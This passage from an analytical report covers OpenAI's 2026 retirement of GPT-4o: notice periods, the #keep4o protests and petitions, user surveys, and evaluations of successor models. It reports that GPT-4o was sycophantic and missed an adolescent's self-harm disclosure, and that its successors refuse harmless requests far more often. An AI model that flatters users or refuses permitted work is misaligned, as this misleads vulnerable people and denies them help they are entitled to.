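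The table compares the notice OpenAI gave for each version with the minimum it now publishes for that type of model. The dates come from the August and November 2026 versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

| Version in the API | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Published minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days | 3 months |
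| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |

The last two snapshots appear to be getting half the notice they should. They are ordinary dated versions of GPT-4o rather than specialised variants like chatgpt-4o-latest, so OpenAI's six-month minimum should apply. OpenAI had published that minimum by August, before it gave notice in October.

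On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice period and does not invoke the exception for safety or compliance. On the same day, it also gave three months' notice for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so it is unlikely that it was singling out GPT-4o because of the lawsuits or the protests. It had given six months' notice for the original GPT-5 in June, and it gave the same for GPT-5.1 on 1 October.

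With six months' notice, the last two snapshots would have stayed available until 14 April 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, which they have to arrange with its sales team.

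## The case for keeping GPT-4o

ChatGPT users who moved to the API did not get back the version of GPT-4o they knew. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version to a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it still had not done so by August 2026. In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user called this a breach of trust and said that people who built an app, a way of thinking or a relationship around a model should be able to count on keeping it, or at least on getting an equivalent.

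### What users said they were losing

Some users were losing a tool they used for work, and others were losing a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another user had a companion named Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Copying chats and instructions into a newer model would not have helped this user, because they believed Rui existed only in GPT-4o. Lai calls such attachments "platform-bound companionship" because the user cannot take the companion to another company.

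Supporters also described GPT-4o as an aid for disabled people. PiunikaWeb (2026) quoted a petition supporter who said the model had helped them recover from cognitive difficulties after a spinal cord injury. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called it a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, who often find the world inaccessible.

The movement ran its own survey to support this claim and published results from 645 people in a May case file (#Keep4o Community, 2026). Of the respondents with disabilities, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. Among all users, 75% said their relationships with other people had improved while they had stable access to it.

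People who care most about a model are the most likely to answer a survey like this, so the percentages are weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general. The movement also compared the model's benefits to those of antidepressants. Drug trials assign treatment at random to find out whether it causes an improvement, whereas this survey asked people to describe their lives before, during and after stable access. Even so, disabled users are good judges of whether a tool helps them write or plan their day, and OpenAI did not discuss accessibility when it announced the retirement.

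Supporters disagreed about how much of the safety case against GPT-4o to accept. The press release denied that the model was excessively flattering. But Keep4o, a supporters' web page from before the retirement, blamed an update in late March 2025 for making it intensely sycophantic, and linked that update to Adam Raine's death on 11 April. On this view, OpenAI had damaged a good model and should have offered a stable version of it. But the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy finished rolling out two weeks after Adam died, so its withdrawal doesn't show that later versions were free of whatever went wrong in his case. A stable version would also have kept any faults the model already had.

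### The right to choose and the disputed promises

Many protesters thought they should be able to choose the model they paid for. One user Lai quotes wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. OpenAI had strengthened the argument in August 2025 by restoring GPT-4o only to paying users, which made the model a reason to subscribe.

It is unclear how many people subscribed for that reason. PiunikaWeb cited an October report in which 47% of paying users named GPT-4o as their main reason for subscribing. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of all users used GPT-4o each day. Even if just one user in 50 paid for ChatGPT, that would be 5% of paying users. Some subscribers would not have opened GPT-4o every day, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

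The protesters' better argument rested on what OpenAI had told them, since a subscription to a changing service doesn't normally include a right to one version of it forever. Besides Altman's August promise of notice, they often cited his statement that the company had "no plans to sunset 4o". He made it in the livestreamed public question session where he also promised paying adults access to GPT-4o for the time being. The press release dates the livestream to 29 October 2025, but OpenAI's own list of broadcasts gives 28 October.

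The #keep4o movement accused Altman of knowing in October that GPT-4o would be retired, and of hiding it to keep subscribers through the holidays. Its evidence was mainly the order of events, but OpenAI could have had no plans to remove the model in October and then decided to do so in January. The movement also pointed out that the retirement fell on the deadline Senator Elizabeth Warren had set for OpenAI to provide financial information, which could easily be a coincidence.

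Two other statements would give subscribers a stronger complaint, if supporters reported them accurately. According to the press release, someone asked in the livestream whether adults would get legacy models back without rerouting, and Altman answered "Yes". The movement says OpenAI never delivered this. Keep4o also reports that OpenAI emailed users in December to say GPT-4o would stay in ChatGPT even if API access ended, which would have given subscribers good reason to renew. OpenAI announced the model's retirement less than two months later.

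### Petitions, cancellations and calls for open weights

After the January announcement, supporters revived a Change.org petition that Sophie Witt had started in April 2025. It had more than 13,000 signatures on 2 February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb, and Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o* later put the total at about 21,900. Some people may have signed in 2025, so the total does not measure opposition to the February retirement alone. A narrower petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, asked OpenAI to stop rerouting GPT-4o's users and collected at least 513 signatures.

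In a press release of 10 February, supporters threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike". They would cancel their subscriptions on 13 February unless OpenAI restored access, apologised and published the text-only weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by the end of the previous day. OpenAI retired the models on schedule. The number of people who cancelled is not publicly known.

The main demand of another petition, *Save GPT-4o*, was that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its answers. Others could then run the model on their own computers, and people like Rui's user could keep it indefinitely, whatever OpenAI later decided. But OpenAI could not recall the weights or add safeguards to other people's copies, which would be a serious drawback if GPT-4o is as risky as its critics believe. Storing the weights without publishing them would avoid this problem. OpenAI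 could still bring the model back later, but users would not have access in the meantime.

In March, supporters turned to consumer law. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) told subscribers in 29 countries how to complain to OpenAI and then to a European Consumer Centre, a free service that mediates cross-border disputes. Its template letter asked for GPT-4o's return or a partial refund. The guide explains that the relevant EU directive requires a company to give clear advance notice of a change and to let customers leave free of charge if the change does them more than minor harm. Those rights could help someone who wanted to leave ChatGPT, but they would not require OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

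By May the #Keep4o Community had added a more modest proposal, that OpenAI either restore GPT-4o for paying users or charge them extra for a "legacy tier" with daily usage limits. The model would stay frozen, so OpenAI would pay to run it but not to train it further. The proposal addresses computing costs, but OpenAI would still have to maintain the model's safeguards and accept the legal risk of offering it.

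The campaign cited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a company that had kept an old model available to subscribers and formally committed to preserving model weights. The campaign asked OpenAI for a written reply within three weeks and said the company had answered neither its earlier appeals nor its survey. OpenAI had publicly explained its decision in January, but it did not offer open weights or a paid legacy tier in that announcement.

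### What protesters asked for in their posts

The campaign's documents featured open weights prominently, but ordinary posts rarely mentioned them. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. About 27,600 posts made a specific demand, and only 3.5% of these asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

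Accountability was the most common demand, made in 46% of the posts that asked for something. It included calls for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for their effects. Of the same posts, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 21% wanted OpenAI to stop interfering with the model's behaviour, for instance through rerouting. A post could make several demands, so the categories overlap. Posts that made demands but didn't ask for access outnumbered those that asked only for access by about three to one.

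About 13% of the posts that made demands objected to how people portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or delusional. OpenAI and its staff had given users some cause to complain. During the GPT-5 launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. On 30 January 2026, according to the press release, an employee posted an invitation to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach. Whatever the intention, this was a poor way to treat customers who had just learned they would lose something they cared about.

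Wu's percentages are shares of posts, and the average account wrote almost ten, so a few very active protesters could have had a large effect on the results. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to use the campaign's hashtag, which excludes users who were content to lose GPT-4o.

The coding is another source of uncertainty. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only the coding of users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o, by comparing how five models and one human coded 200 posts. They agreed reasonably well on the main reasons, but Wu has not done the same check on the coding of demands, which produced the 46%, 42% and 21% figures. The campaign's case file used a collection of the same size and dates three months before Wu's paper was published, which suggests some contact between Wu and the campaign. The case file assigned a main theme to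 41,085 posts and the paper to 44,334, so the counts depend somewhat on how the coding was done. The broad pattern is more reliable than small differences between categories.

Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied the first protests in more detail. Two researchers read 1,482 English #keep4o posts from 381 accounts, all written between 6 and 14 August 2025. They found emotional attachment to GPT-4o in about 27% of the posts, practical dependence on it in 13%, and both in 6%. They agreed closely in their coding, so it is more dependable than Wu's. But nine days of English posts on X can't show how the movement changed over the next six months, or what protesters writing in other languages thought.

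Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public campaign. The language of rights appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of other posts. Among posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%, though that figure comes from only 31 posts. Lai reports only an association, and people who think in terms of rights may be more likely to say that a company forced something on them. The #keep4o movement nevertheless presented the finding as proof that taking away choice had made the revolt predictable.

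Users were growing attached to ChatGPT long before the #keep4o protests. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum. Posts about emotional attachment and about using ChatGPT for mental health support began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The timing suggests that GPT-4o encouraged attachment, though other changes in ChatGPT and its users may have contributed.

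### Whether newer models lost GPT-4o's empathy

Protesters often said that the newer models were less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The study ran each conversation five times on each of three models, producing 2,100 replies. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the average scores for three of these qualities. Advice safety means avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical matters to professionals.

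| Model | Empathy | Crisis detection | Advice safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 8.41 | 9.70 |
| o4-mini | 8.80 | 8.93 | 9.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.83 | 9.20 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but those in crisis detection and advice safety were not. The largest gaps appeared within particular conversations. When a 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher on advice safety, 9.68 against 7.64.

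These results are a weak answer to the protesters, because Keeman and Keeman did not test the models the protesters were comparing. They used the API rather than ChatGPT, and they tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, while OpenAI was directing subscribers to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those models could differ from GPT-5-mini in tone as well as ability.

The scoring has problems too. The judge is a product of Keido Labs, a company Michael Keeman founded, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of independent clinicians. It based its scores on qualities such as emotional attunement and validation, but a user who missed GPT-4o's humour or enthusiasm might have counted those as empathy too. All three models also scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for differences between them.

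Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o felt more caring because it was less consistent and users remembered its best responses. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it attracted no comparable movement. They reply that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, so few ordinary users saw its best responses. However, it was also available in ChatGPT until the day OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

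Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, had 490 people compare replies from the chat versions of GPT-4o and the first GPT-5 in 850 conversations about personal matters and everyday life. The evaluators did not know which model had written each reply. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%. Surge AI called this a clear preference, but a gap of that size would appear about one time in eight even if people had no preference. The evaluators noticed sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's. Some found GPT-5 too detached, so committed protesters were not the only people who complained about its manner. The test did not cover GPT-5.2.

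The 2026 study *When Better Means Less*, which the complaint guide cited, did test the successors. It compared 2,310 replies from chatgpt-4o-latest and the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. One part used 60 questions to measure false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. The rate rose from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 17.7%, the figure the guide gives for GPT-5.2. When five language models from four companies judged the replies by a stricter standard that included partial refusals, the rate rose from 15.2% to 42.8%.

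The two scoring methods gave very different refusal rates, so the exact figures are unreliable, but both showed a substantial increase. OpenAI's January promise to work on overcautious replies makes that increase more believable. The rates don't show how often the models refused ordinary requests, because the 60 questions were a special test.

*When Better Means Less* lists its authors' affiliations as "Independent Researcher" and "Anthropic", one of OpenAI's main competitors. An affiliation alone doesn't show that Anthropic commissioned or approved the work. The paper's code also appears on GitHub under the topic "keep4o", which suggests sympathy with the protesters. These facts don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

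Other results were mixed. The newer models produced full original content in only 5.1% of creative tasks, down from 34.3%, and used far fewer exclamation marks. These changes could make a model seem less warm even if it recognised users' feelings just as well. But the newer models followed the context of long conversations better and scored about the same as GPT-4o on standard benchmarks.

The researchers collected their data on 2 February 2026, before OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's tone and released GPT-5.3 Instant. The study therefore supports complaints about the replacements available when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, but it can't show whether later models had the same faults.
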